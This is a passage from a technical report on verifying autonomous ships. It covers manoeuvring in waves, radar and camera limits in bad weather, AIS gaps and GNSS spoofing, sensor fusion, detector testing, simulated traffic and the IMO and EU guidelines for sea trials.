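where ω is 2π divided by the wave period, U is the ship's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and β is the angle between the ship's course and the direction in which the waves travel. At 12 knots, a ship meets eight-second waves from ahead every 5.4 seconds, but waves from astern pass it only every 16 seconds. A filter tuned for head waves would let much of the 16-second motion through, and the rudder would keep chasing it. Bryne and colleagues' filter can adapt because it estimates the encounter frequency from the ship's own pitching. To check that this works, testers have to run the ship with the waves behind it as well as ahead.

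SINTEF's *Dynamic positioning* explains that filters introduce a lag into the control loop, so engineers should not filter more than necessary. A controller can partly compensate for this lag by estimating the drift force and countering it before the ship moves. In the model tests in *An application of dynamic positioning control using wave feed forward* (2001), this significantly improved accuracy in waves of 3.5 metres or more. A controller that reacts only to position errors may therefore perform well in a moderate sea but react too slowly in a rough one.

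### Turning, stopping and staying on track

Hasnan, Yasukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Study of ship turning in irregular waves*, measured how waves change a turn. They steered a model of a 320-metre tanker into head waves equivalent to 4.5 metres, put the rudder over by 35 degrees and let the model circle. The table gives their results for turns to starboard, scaled up to the full-size ship. Advance is the distance the ship travels along its original course by the time it has turned 90 degrees.

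| Speed before the turn | Advance, calm water | Advance, waves | Drift per full circle, calm water | Drift per full circle, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 knots (13 in waves) | 1,000 m | 930 m | 100 m | 190 m |
| 10 knots | 950 m | 870 m | 70 m | 230 m |
| 5 knots | 890 m | 660 m | not reported | 630 m |

The fastest runs used the same propeller speed in both conditions, so the waves alone slowed the tanker by 2.5 knots. The advance was shorter because the waves came from ahead and pushed the tanker back, so it does not indicate better handling. Waves from astern would probably carry the tanker further along its original course.

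Drift is the more serious problem. Hasnan and colleagues derive a formula in which drift per circle grows with the square of the wave height and shrinks with the square of the ship's speed. Halving the speed should therefore quadruple the drift, but in the tests, slowing from 10 to 5 knots increased it by a factor of 2.7. Slowing down, a natural response to danger, thus makes the ship harder to keep in place in waves.

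A slow ship in high waves may stop responding to its rudder. In *Experimental study on turning characteristics of KVLCC2 tanker in long-crested irregular waves*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested a model of the tanker in sea state 6, with waves of four to six metres. At a propeller speed that would give four knots in calm water, the model could not turn in most runs. When the waves came from the port side or the port quarter (behind and to the left), the rudder could not overcome their force. A fallback state that slows the ship to four knots could therefore leave it unable to steer in such seas.

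Runs in the same sea state gave fairly consistent results. When Hasnan and colleagues used five wave patterns with the same significant wave height, drift typically varied by about 9% from run to run. Stern, Sanada and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental and CFD Study of KCS Turning Circles in Waves*, found that a container ship's turns in waves all fit a single circle once they corrected for the distance and direction of the drift. An approver can therefore compare drift distance and direction between a simulator and a real ship.

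A ship can drift at an angle to the wind. In simulations reported in *Effect of Load Condition on Turning Performance of a VLCC* (2018), a large tanker drifted at 20 to 30 degrees to the direction of the waves, and it drifted further when empty than when full. If a ship has to wait for help in a particular area, the owner should also work out how large that area needs to be when the ship is empty.

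Current changes the ship's path over the ground. In a two-knot current from the side, a ship moving through the water at 12 knots has to point about 10 degrees into the current to stay on track. A ship at four knots has to point 30 degrees into it, and a ship at two knots cannot stay on track. The 90-metre container ship from the earlier examples needs 0.4 nautical miles and four minutes to stop from 12 knots. If a two-knot current carries it forward during that time, it covers 0.53 nautical miles over the ground. The extra distance matters if there is a reef ahead, but not if the obstacle is another vessel drifting in the same current.

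Currents that vary with depth can also push a ship sideways. *Transient wave resistance upon a real shear current* (2017) calculates the forces on a ship turning in the Columbia River delta. For part of the turn, the sideways force was more than half as large as the resistance force. A simulator that treats the current as uniform would leave out this sideways force.

### Radar in rain and rough seas

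Radar detects a vessel when its echo stands out from the random noise in the receiver. The ratio of echo power to noise power is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. It also determines how precisely the radar measures distance. The standard deviation of the error is

σ = c / (2B√(2·SNR))

where c is the speed of light and B is the receiver's bandwidth. A loss of 6 decibels (dB) divides the SNR by about four. Since the error depends on the square root of the SNR, it doubles. With a bandwidth of 20 megahertz, the error is 0.53 metres at an SNR of 20 dB and 1.06 metres at 14 dB.

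An extra half-metre hardly matters to a 90-metre ship, but losing the radar echo altogether matters much more. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so a 6 dB loss cuts the distance at which the radar can detect a given vessel by about 29%, and a 12 dB loss halves it.

Rain weakens the radar signal on the way out and the echo on the way back. The loss in decibels per kilometre is kR^α, where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and k and α depend on the radar's frequency. If the loss is half a decibel per kilometre, the echo from a vessel six kilometres away loses 6 dB over the round trip. Raindrops also return echoes. Ships often carry a second radar with a longer wavelength, which rain affects less but which shows less detail. Fog absorbs much less of the signal than heavy rain does at the usual marine frequencies, so radar often still works when cameras do not.

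Radar echoes from waves, known as sea clutter, are strongest close to the ship and can look like those of a small boat. A more powerful transmitter does not help, because it strengthens the clutter as much as the boat's echo. The software can ignore weak echoes near the ship, but it may then ignore the boat too. A low boat also disappears behind wave crests at times.

### Spray, glare and a pitching camera

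Salt spray on a camera lens blurs the whole image, and glare from a low sun on the water can hide a boat. Wipers, heated covers and a second camera facing another way help, but spray can wet every camera on the same mast at once.

The ship's motion also affects the measurements. A single camera can estimate distance from how far below the horizontal a boat appears. From 20 metres above the water, a boat two kilometres away is only 0.57 degrees below the horizontal. If the ship's motion sensor is wrong by a tenth of a degree, the estimate could be as low as 1.7 kilometres or as high as 2.4. The camera can correct for this by finding the horizon in the image, but not in fog or on a dark night.

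Pitching also blurs the image. If the ship pitches three degrees each way every six seconds, the camera turns at up to about three degrees per second. At that rate, an exposure of one fiftieth of a second smears a point 2 kilometres away over 2.2 metres, which is taller than a person in a kayak. Exposures are usually longer at night, which makes the blur worse.

### The Texas A&M and ABS weather study

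The 2026 simulator from Patil and colleagues at Texas A&M University and ABS has scales from 0 to 10 for rain, fog and sea state. A rain setting of 10 means 100 millimetres per hour. The fog setting determines the amount of water in the air and the visibility, and the sea-state setting determines the height and period of the waves. The simulator calculates how much rain and fog weaken the radar signal, then uses the resulting signal-to-noise ratio to set the size of the random errors it adds to the other vessels' positions and velocities.

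The researchers modelled the seabed at Houston and Los Angeles but report weather results only for Los Angeles. They ran one Imazu encounter, in which one vessel crossed ahead and another approached head-on from seven kilometres away. All three ships were 175-metre container ships travelling at 10 metres per second, and the target ships held their course.

| | Ideal | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
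| Rain | none | 50 mm/h | 100 mm/h |
| Water in the air (fog) | none | 0.25 g/m³ | 0.5 g/m³ |
| Significant wave height | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Closest distance to crossing vessel | 606 m | 607 m | 610 m |
| Closest distance to head-on vessel | 701 m | 784 m | 1,137 m |
| Speed error | 1.1 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Heading error | 0.343° | 0.350° | 0.355° |

In the worst weather, radar errors made the collision warning switch on and off while the other vessels were still outside the danger zone. The ship turned too early and swung up to 55 degrees off course, compared with 31.5 degrees in ideal conditions. Its passing distances were the largest in this weather, but Patil and colleagues point out that such unnecessary manoeuvres could be dangerous in heavy traffic. An approver should therefore count false alarms and unnecessary turns as well as measure passing distances.

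A high-power radar reduced the problem. In severe weather, the closest distance to the head-on vessel was 771 metres with this radar, near its value in good weather. With a low-power radar it was 1,089 metres, and the heading error was larger, at 0.412 degrees. The researchers report a single value for each condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with different random errors.

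The study probably understates the effects of bad weather. Its severe case has waves of only 1.5 metres, and its radar model leaves out sea clutter, so the waves move the ship but do not hide other vessels from its radar. Yasukawa (2006) measured how a model of the same type of container ship turned in sea states 4 and 5, where waves can reach four metres, and those measurements could be used to check the simulated ship in rougher water.

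In severe weather, the radar errors reached about 60 metres in position and 15 metres per second in velocity. With the study's bandwidth, the formula gives a 60-metre error only when the echo is about 130 times weaker than the noise, or about 14 times weaker if the 60 metres represents three standard deviations. A real radar would probably have lost a vessel with an echo that weak unless it combined many pulses. The simulated radar selects vessels by range and line of sight, so the software received a very noisy position when a real radar might have given it none.

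Patil and colleagues also describe a planner that allows for sensor errors. It rules out any velocity that could lead to a collision if the other vessel's true position and velocity differ from the estimates by up to a set limit. This is sensible for small errors, but in the head-on encounter, a limit of 15 metres per second would rule out every velocity available to a ship with a top speed of 10 metres per second, and the planner would order the ship to stop.

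### Checking the accident figures

To motivate their study, Patil and colleagues link nearly 80% of groundings and contacts (collisions with objects other than ships) and about 70% of fatalities to severe weather. The passage refers to EMSA reports, but the source they cite for these figures is Eliopoulou, Alissafaki and Papanikolaou (2023), *Statistical Analysis of Accidents and Review of Safety Level of Passenger Ships*, which covers only passenger ships and takes its data from a commercial database.

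Eliopoulou and colleagues report adverse weather in 73% to 83% of accidents in some groups of cruise ship and ferry groundings and contacts. But for passenger ships without vehicle decks, the weather was unknown in 87% of contacts. They do not report what share of all fatalities occurred in bad weather.

EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* covers all the main ship types from 2015 to 2024. Loss of propulsion, collisions and contacts made up 57% of the events involving ships. EMSA puts 29.4% of contributing factors in a broad "environment" category, so this figure does not measure how many accidents bad weather caused. An approver should not apply the 80% figure to cargo ships.

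Eliopoulou and colleagues conclude that weather contributes mainly to groundings and contacts, while collisions depend more on fog. This suggests that collision-avoidance tests should concentrate on poor visibility, and coastal tests on wind and waves. However, the pattern comes from crewed ships, where people can keep watch by eye when the radar is cluttered.

### When the effects combine

A rough sea can shorten the detection range just when the ship needs more room. Suppose the container ship is approaching a stationary fishing boat at 12 knots. In calm water its radar detects the boat at 3 nautical miles. The software takes one minute to confirm the detection and the operator takes three to understand it, during which the ship covers 0.8 miles. It then needs 0.4 miles to stop and should stay 0.3 miles clear, so it needs 1.5 miles in total.

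In rough weather, a 9 dB weaker signal reduces the detection range to about 1.8 miles. Because the echo comes and goes, confirmation takes two minutes. The ship needs 0.5 miles to stop with the wind and current behind it, and 0.5 miles of clearance because it will drift afterwards. The total is now 2 miles. (These figures are invented, apart from the effect of the weaker signal.)

| Conditions | Detection range | Distance needed | Distance to spare |
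|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3.0 miles | 1.5 miles | 1.5 miles |
| Shorter detection range only | 1.8 miles | 1.5 miles | 0.3 miles |
| More room needed only | 3.0 miles | 2.0 miles | 1.0 mile |
| Both | 1.8 miles | 2.0 miles | −0.2 miles |

An autonomous ship could pass separate tests of its radar in bad weather and its handling in waves, but fail when it faces poor radar data and waves together. It could avoid this failure by slowing down earlier, as long as it keeps enough speed to steer. Testers should therefore combine bad sensor data with rough water in the same run, and repeat the run at several speeds.

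### Writing a weather limit

The example ship's operational envelope allows a significant wave height of up to 2.5 metres. This limit needs a stated measuring method and averaging period, because significant wave height describes a series of waves. The largest of 1,000 waves is typically about 1.9 times the significant height. At that limit, with a wave every seven seconds, the ship would typically meet a wave of about 4.7 metres every two hours while still within its envelope.

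A single wave-height limit also leaves out wave direction and ship speed, both of which made a large difference in Kim and colleagues' tests. A better limit might allow waves of 2.5 metres from ahead but only 1.8 metres from the side, and set a minimum ship speed for each direction. The owner would have to support these figures with tests or validated simulations.

Wind and wave limits should also be consistent with each other. For typical North Sea conditions, Halvorsen and colleagues pair waves of 2.5 metres with an average wind of 9.8 metres per second, and waves of 5.5 metres with 14.6 metres per second. In open water, the example ship would usually reach its wave limit long before its wind limit of 15 metres per second, so trials near the wave limit may provide no evidence about the strongest wind the envelope allows. In a sheltered harbour, the ship could reach its wind limit first.

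### Knowing when the limit is near

A ship can estimate wave height from its own motion, from a dedicated wave radar or from nearby buoys. Each has drawbacks. A large ship barely responds to short waves, for example, and a buoy 20 miles away may be in calmer water. Rising thruster use is another clue, because it shows the ship is working harder to stay in place. *Adaptive Control for Marine Vessels Against Harsh Environmental Variation* (2019) proposes an observer, a program that compares the vessel's predicted and measured behaviour and raises an alarm when the wave force grows. In its simulation, shelter protects the vessel from the larger waves for only the first 150 seconds. A ship coming out from behind a headland could face a similar change, so past measurements alone may give little warning.

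Sensor limits need monitoring too. The ship could record the distance at which its radar first detects known buoys and other vessels, and slow down or treat itself as outside its operating envelope if that distance falls too far. This would be a useful check on how rain and clutter affect detection. Most of these targets return much stronger echoes than a kayak, however, so the ship would still need a separate allowance for small boats.

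An alarm at 2.5 metres comes too late if the waiting area is two hours away. The ship has to predict the wave height two hours ahead, for example by adding the forecast rise to its current measurement. Suppose the measurement has a standard error of 0.2 metres and the forecast rise one of 0.3 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is

√(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 metres

To be 95% confident that wave height will stay below 2.5 metres, the ship needs a margin of 1.645 × 0.36, or about 0.6 metres, so it should head for shelter when the predicted height reaches 1.9 metres. A better forecast would reduce the margin and let the ship sail on more days, which gives the owner a reason to invest in one.

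This calculation assumes that the errors are as large in a developing storm as on a typical day and that the forecast is right on average. Both assumptions can fail, especially where a strong tide runs against the wind and makes the waves steeper than forecast. An approver should ask how large the errors were on the days when waves actually exceeded the limit.

The ship also needs a lower wave-height threshold for resuming its voyage than for stopping. If the two are nearly equal, small measurement errors could make the ship switch back and forth, much like the collision warnings in the Texas A&M study. Waiting until the estimated wave height has stayed well below the stopping limit for half an hour, for instance, would prevent most of this switching.

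## Detecting and predicting other vessels with incomplete data

Bad weather can hide a boat from radar and cameras, but navigation software may also lack information about nearby vessels on a clear day. Many small vessels do not carry AIS, and vessels that do carry it sometimes broadcast wrong data. The software also has to predict what each vessel will do next, which no sensor can measure.

### Which ships must carry AIS

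According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, SOLAS requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Crews must keep it on at all times, except where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information. A flag state may exempt certain ships.

The Government of Canada's *Section 3. Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?* lists pleasure craft and fishing vessels among those outside the SOLAS rule. According to the Government of Canada's *Section 2. How does the Automatic Identification System work on board ships?*, some EU members are stricter and require AIS on vessels over 15 metres long, including fishing boats. Small commercial vessels and cruising yachts need not carry AIS at sea, according to *Automatic identification system (AIS)*, a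 guide from the RYA, the British boating association. Their owners can choose to install a simpler version called Class B.

The 90-metre container ship from the earlier examples could therefore meet a trawler with AIS in one country's waters and an identical trawler without it in the next.

### How old an AIS report can be

Ships that must carry AIS use Class A equipment. It reports a ship's position every 2 to 10 seconds while the ship is under way, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Types Of Automatic Identification Systems (Per ITU-R M.1371 And IEC Standards)*. Class B equipment reports less often and transmits at lower power. The Class A intervals in the table come from the 2006 edition of the technical standard by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and the Class B intervals come from an equipment manual, ManualsLib's *Class B systems*.

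| Equipment and movement | Nominal interval | Distance the vessel covers |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, 12 knots, steady course | 10 seconds | 62 m |
| Class A, 12 knots, changing course | 3.3 seconds | 21 m |
| Class B, 12 knots | 30 seconds | 185 m |
| Class B, 1.5 knots | 3 minutes | 139 m |

Real intervals between AIS messages can be much longer than the standard specifies. *Comprehensive Analysis of Automatic Identification System (AIS) Data* (2014) found them less reliable than specified. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) examined about 222 million messages from 33,635 vessels, and many of the tracks had average gaps of more than ten minutes. A ship at 12 knots covers two nautical miles in ten minutes. However, an archive contains only the messages its receivers picked up, so a ship a few miles from the sender may have received more messages than the archive shows.

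*Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) attributes gaps in AIS data to too many vessels transmitting in one area, poor equipment on the vessel or at the receiver, and crews who switch AIS off. The first cause is especially a problem for navigation software because it occurs in heavy traffic.

### Wrong entries

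Position, course and speed come from the ship's sensors. An installer enters the ship's identity and dimensions, the crew enters voyage details, and either can make mistakes. *Data Processing Framework for Ship Performance Analysis* (2022) cites a 2007 study in which 2% of identity numbers, about 18% of ship dimensions and 30% of navigation statuses were wrong. Equipment and practice may have improved since then, but Professional Mariner's *Coast Guard* reports that, according to the US Coast Guard, half of American towing vessels were transmitting incorrect data.

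A wrong navigation status could lead software to treat a moving ship as anchored. Wrong dimensions can also cause errors, because AIS reports the position of an antenna and the software has to work out where the rest of the hull is. If a 300-metre ship has its antenna 50 metres from the stern, but the installer entered 50 metres from the bow, the software would place the bow 200 metres behind its real position.

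Two vessels can also broadcast the same identity number because of a configuration error or a reused transmitter. To the software, they may then look like one vessel jumping between two places. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) warns that such duplicates, and old messages sent again, can look like interference with satellite positioning.

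### Vessels that do not appear on AIS

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. They found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity did not appear in public tracking data.

These percentages probably overstate the share of vessels whose AIS signals a passing ship would not receive. Most of the untracked transport and energy vessels were in areas where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many may have been broadcasting normally. However, the satellite images mainly show objects longer than 15 metres, so the figures leave out most of the small boats that are least likely to carry AIS.

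*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) estimates that deliberate disabling of AIS hides up to 6% of the activity of commercial fishing vessels that carry it. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11–16% of unseen fishing activity to disabling and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. Stricter enforcement against crews who switch AIS off would therefore leave most of the gap in the data, so an autonomous ship needs to detect the missing vessels with its own sensors.

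### False satellite positions

AIS positions normally come from satellite navigation, which an attacker can falsify, or "spoof", by broadcasting a stronger counterfeit signal. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for spoofing in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

The researchers flagged a position if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than five kilometres from where the vessel's earlier movement suggested it would be. An episode began when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window failed these checks. They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the total. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. They then looked for places where several vessels had reported similar false movements at the same time.

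The analysis produced 31 hotspots. Outside reports or events support spoofing as the explanation for 13 of them, and another nine have distinctive patterns, such as many ships' tracks jumping along parallel lines at once. The evidence for the other nine is weaker. One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed aground for more than five weeks. False tracks at exactly the same latitude had appeared there in January, so an owner with this analysis could have had months of warning.

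Raymaker and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they excluded short episodes and displacements of less than five kilometres. Smaller displacements can still be dangerous. An error of one kilometre in another vessel's position could make a passing distance of 0.71 nautical miles look like less than 0.2.

Spoofing can also corrupt an autonomous ship's own position. Dozens of vessels near Gaza suddenly appeared to be at an airport in Jordan. If the ship and another vessel both received the same false signal, AIS would place them at almost the same point, while radar would still measure the real distance between them. Software that compares AIS with radar could detect the problem and stop using satellite positions, but the ship would then need another way to work out its position and avoid reefs, such as matching radar echoes to the coastline.

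A few crews falsify their own AIS data. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably doing so, depending on how strict the criteria were. In these cases, own ship's satellite position remains correct, and radar can show that the other vessel is not at the position it broadcasts.

### Combining radar, cameras and AIS

Sensor fusion combines these sources into one track for each vessel. The software first moves every AIS position forward to the time of the latest radar measurement, using the reported course and speed. It then converts all the measurements to the same coordinates and determines which belong to the same vessel. It can match two measurements only if the distance between them is within a limit based on their expected errors. Finally, it averages the matched measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

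Matching is hardest with cameras, because a single camera measures direction much better than distance. Two boats in the same direction can look close together in an image even if they are a mile apart. *NavEYE* (2026) therefore matches AIS to radar first, using several criteria, then matches the result to the camera image. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) reviews other ways of matching AIS to images, including work on inland waterways in low light.

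The software matches an AIS report to a radar echo only if their positions are within a set distance of each other. A yacht with Class B equipment can move 185 metres between reports, so the limit has to allow for roughly that much uncertainty. But with a limit that wide, the software may match the yacht's AIS report to the radar echo of a kayak 100 metres away and treat the two vessels as one. Testers can check for this by placing small boats without AIS close to vessels that have it.

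### How a one-knot error changes an encounter

In the earlier crossing example, own ship heads north at 12 knots while a vessel 4 nautical miles north and 3 east of it heads west. If the other vessel's speed is s knots, the formula for the distance at the closest point of approach simplifies to

DCPA = |4s − 36| / √(s² + 144)

| Other vessel's speed | DCPA | Result if neither ship manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
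| 12 knots | 0.71 miles | The other vessel crosses ahead |
| 11 knots | 0.49 miles | The other vessel crosses ahead |
| 10 knots | 0.26 miles | The other vessel crosses ahead |
| 9 knots | 0 | Collision |
| 8 knots | 0.28 miles | Own ship crosses ahead |

A one-knot speed error therefore changes the predicted passing distance by about 400 metres. If the software gives way only when that distance is below 0.6 miles, it will turn for a vessel at 11 knots but not for one at 12. A small course error can have the same effect. If the other vessel travels at 12 knots but heads five degrees south of west, the distance is again 0.49 miles.

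If a vessel has slowed down since its last AIS report, the error in its predicted position can be larger than the error from rounding in the message. Class B reports give speed in steps of 0.1 knots, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *AIS Standard Class B Equipment Position Report (Message 18)*, and this rounding changes the prediction by about 20 metres at most.

Fusion can make such an error harder to notice. Suppose the latest AIS report gives 12 knots, but the vessel has just slowed to 11 and the radar measures this correctly. The software assumes a standard error of 0.2 knots for AIS and 0.5 for radar. Weighting each speed by one over the square of its error gives

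(12/0.2² + 11/0.5²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.5²) = 11.86 knots

The two measurements are close enough to match, so the software raises no alarm. It predicts a passing distance of 0.68 miles when the real one is 0.49. Its calculated standard error for the combined speed estimate is only 0.19 knots, but the true speed is more than four standard errors from that estimate. The software should therefore give AIS reports less weight as they age, and keep a separate radar track to show when the two sources start to diverge.

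Radar's speed errors are difficult to measure for vessels without AIS, which matter most here. *Estimating Speed Error of Commercial Radar Tracking to Inform Whale–Ship Strike Mitigation* uses AIS data to study radar speed errors, including those for smaller vessels that carry Class B. For a boat without AIS, testers would have to put a satellite receiver on board and record its track themselves.

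### Kayaks and fishing gear

A kayak usually has no AIS and returns only a weak radar echo, so the ship relies mainly on its camera to detect it. In a camera image with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a four-metre kayak one kilometre away is about seven pixels wide when side-on and about one pixel wide when pointing towards the ship. At 12 knots, the container ship covers that kilometre in 2.7 minutes. It needs about 740 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking within 42 seconds of detecting the kayak.

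A long fishing net may show only a few small floats on the surface, and the boat that set it may be out of sight. If the software detects two floats, it still has to work out whether a net connects them or the ship can safely pass between them. A local fisherman would often know from the season and the spacing of the floats. Developers could add known fishing grounds to the ship's charts, but the charts would not show where the nets are on a particular day.

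### Why average accuracy says little about missed boats

Most camera systems use learned detectors, which are programs trained on labelled images. A developer might report that such a program is 98% accurate, but this average depends heavily on what the test images show.

In Paolo and colleagues' satellite study, a program identified objects in radar images with more than 97% accuracy. It detected more than 90% of vessels 50 metres or longer, compared with more than 70% of 25-metre vessels. Satellite radar is very different from a ship's camera, but small vessels are harder to detect with both.

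Suppose a test set contains 9,900 merchant ships and 100 kayaks, and the program detects 99% of the ships and 60% of the kayaks. Its overall detection rate is 98.6%. Raising the kayak rate to 90% would increase the overall rate to only 98.9%, so a developer trying to improve the overall rate has little reason to concentrate on kayaks.

The rate per image can also make a program look worse than it is, because the program gets many chances to detect a boat as the ship approaches. If a program detects a kayak in 60% of images and its misses are independent, it will miss the kayak in ten successive images only about once in 10,000 times. In practice, the misses are related, because the same grey kayak remains in front of the same grey waves. Testers should therefore record, for each encounter, whether the program detected the boat while the ship still had room to avoid it.

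Such a test has to be large. If the program detects the kayak in time in all of 300 independent encounters, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% under those conditions. Repeating this for every combination of four approach speeds, three sea states, and day and night would take 7,200 encounters. ABS's requirement to document training data would help an approver see which of these conditions a developer has covered, but the documents cannot replace missing tests.

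### Replaying recorded traffic

Once the software has detected a vessel, it still has to predict what that vessel will do. Developers can test these predictions with real traffic from AIS archives, but most recorded voyages are uneventful. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* used 49 critical encounters that earlier work had extracted from about 30 gigabytes of data on traffic along US coasts in January 2019. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) points out that some data providers remove reports that look implausible, so archives can also lack unusual behaviour.

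A replayed vessel also follows its recorded track whatever own ship does. Suppose a tanker originally turned to avoid a ferry. If testers replace the ferry with own ship, the replayed tanker will make the same turn, and own ship may avoid a collision without doing anything. If own ship has already turned, the tanker's turn could instead bring the two vessels closer, and the software would fail the test because the tanker did not respond as a real one would have.

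### Simulated vessels that follow the rules

The Intelligent Sailing Model simulates vessels that react to other vessels. Each vessel determines which type of COLREG encounter it is in. If it has to give way in a crossing, it turns at least 45 degrees to starboard, passes behind the other vessel and returns to its route once that vessel is far enough behind. If it is the stand-on vessel, it holds its course and speed. A controller plans the steering for the next 90 seconds and updates the plan every second.

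The researchers tested a container ship and a tanker in 4,049 critical scenarios. The table gives the container ship's result first and the tanker's second.

| | Two model vessels | One model vessel and one that does not react | One model vessel and a replayed vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 2,000 | 2,000 | 49 |
| Reached goal | 98.2% / 98.3% | 97.0% / 95.6% | 98.0% / 95.9% |
| Collisions | 0% / 0% | 2.8% / 4.1% | 0% / 0% |
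| Followed all the formal rules | 94.9% / 83.4% | 95.4% / 91.3% | 100% / 100% |

The model vessels never collided with each other, and about 97% reached their goals across all the tests. The tanker's lower compliance came mainly from a time limit that was too short for such a slow-turning ship. With 15 more seconds, its compliance in encounters between model vessels rose to 92%. No model vessel collided with a replayed vessel either, but this is weaker evidence because 49 successes are compatible with a collision rate of up to 6%.

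In every collision with a vessel that did not react, the model vessel was the stand-on vessel. The researchers had left out last-minute manoeuvres, which are unnecessary when everyone follows the rules. Under COLREG even a stand-on vessel must eventually act, so the model behaves least realistically when a collision is imminent.

This affects tests of other navigation software in two ways. If the software under test fails to give way, the model vessel will continue straight ahead, while a real officer might turn and prevent the collision, so the test would overstate the collision rate. But model vessels never ignore a duty to give way or deliberately turn the wrong way, so the test includes fewer dangerous situations than the software would encounter at sea. These errors may not cancel out. The model also leaves out wind, waves, sailing vessels and fishing boats.

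### Generating dangerous encounters from AIS records

*From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* creates new encounters from ordinary traffic. The researchers selected 1,094 northbound and 2,310 southbound tracks from a year of AIS data covering an area of about three by two nautical miles in the Singapore Strait. They used these tracks to train a variational autoencoder, a program that learns a compressed description of its examples and can produce variations on them.

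The program generated 1,000 tracks for each route. The researchers took 192 from each set, paired them, and shifted one vessel's departure by up to five minutes earlier or later, in 30-second steps. This gives about 774,000 combinations for crossings alone. They kept pairs that came within 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) of each other and met further limits on DCPA, TCPA and location.

The generated tracks covered the routes well, spanning an area 98% as large as that of the real test tracks on one route and 99.8% as large on the other. The encounters also had suitable angles and passing distances, but this is less informative because the researchers had selected them partly by those criteria.

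The method probably makes traffic too orderly. The researchers kept only the dominant flow on each route, adjusted the generated tracks towards the average route and smoothed them before pairing them into encounters. A vessel that stopped unexpectedly or cut across the traffic would probably be lost at one of these stages. The two vessels in an encounter also do not react to each other, because the program generates each track separately. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not fully capture interaction, and they plan to add it, along with expert review.

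In the demonstration, the scoring window opens 100 seconds before the closest approach, when a northbound vessel at the median speed is only about 340 metres from that point. If testers score only what happens inside the window, they will miss whether the software gave way "in ample time". They can set an earlier start, and probably should when testing collision avoidance.

### Do simulated vessels behave like real mariners?

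Neither study tests whether simulated vessels behave like real ones during encounters. The first compares its vessels' behaviour with formal rules, and the second compares individual tracks with real ones. A direct test would hide the second half of many recorded encounters and have the model predict what each vessel did. Researchers could then compare when the real and simulated vessels turned, how far they turned and how closely they passed. If the model gives a range that should contain the real position 90% of the time, they could check whether it does. They could also ask experienced navigators to tell real encounters from simulated ones.

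AIS records would still leave out much of the reason for a ship's movements. A ship that appears to break the rules may have agreed on a manoeuvre by radio or turned to avoid a kayak without AIS. Researchers would need radio recordings, radar data or interviews to separate these cases from real mistakes.

Real mistakes may also be too rare to model well. If mariners make a particular mistake in one encounter out of 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 49 critical encounters a month, as in the American data, collecting that many would take about five years.

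Testers can partly work around this by measuring how the software copes with each kind of behaviour separately. Suppose that, as the stand-on vessel, own ship collides in one encounter out of 10,000 when the other vessel gives way, and in one out of 20 when it does not. If 1% of vessels fail to give way, the overall rate is about six collisions per 10,000 encounters. If 3% fail, it is about 16. The estimate therefore depends largely on the percentage of vessels that fail to give way, which may not be known accurately. But improving the software's response to these vessels will reduce the collision rate in both cases.

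## Full-scale trials and the approvals granted so far

In a full-scale trial at sea, a ship encounters real waves and radar clutter, and vessels whose officers react to it. Trial organisers still decide much of what it encounters, because they need permission to test and must keep everyone nearby safe.

### The IMO's trial guidelines of 2019

Before the MASS Code, trial organisers could use IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* (2019), a three-page circular. It defines a trial as an experiment or series of experiments, over a limited period, to evaluate another way of performing a function or meeting a rule. The flag state authorises the ship to take part, and the coastal or port state may also have to agree. Organisers should make the trial at least as safe as existing rules require, inform anyone it might affect, and suspend or stop it if "safety parameters are exceeded". They have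 to choose these parameters themselves, because the guidelines include no wave height, passing distance or number of encounters.

The people running the trial should also be able to see what the software bases its decisions on. A safety officer who sees only the current rudder angle may take over too soon, unaware that the software plans to turn in 30 seconds.

An owner uses the Code to get a ship approved for service, and a trial under a provisional certificate is one step in that process. The 2019 guidelines cover the trial itself, whether or not anyone plans to certify the ship afterwards. They also apply to any type of ship, so a university can follow them when testing a passenger ferry, which the Code excludes.

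### Permission, trial area and command

The European Commission's *EU Operational Guidelines for Trials of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2020), which are also voluntary, add most of the practical detail. An applicant submits a risk assessment, a test plan with the number of repetitions, a timetable, proof of insurance, and plans for emergencies, cyberattacks and salvage. The applicant also lists the crew functions that the technology will replace. The authority evaluates the application, inspects the ship if necessary, and writes any limits into the authorisation. It can, for example, prohibit trials at night, in poor visibility or in a particular season, or require a guard vessel.

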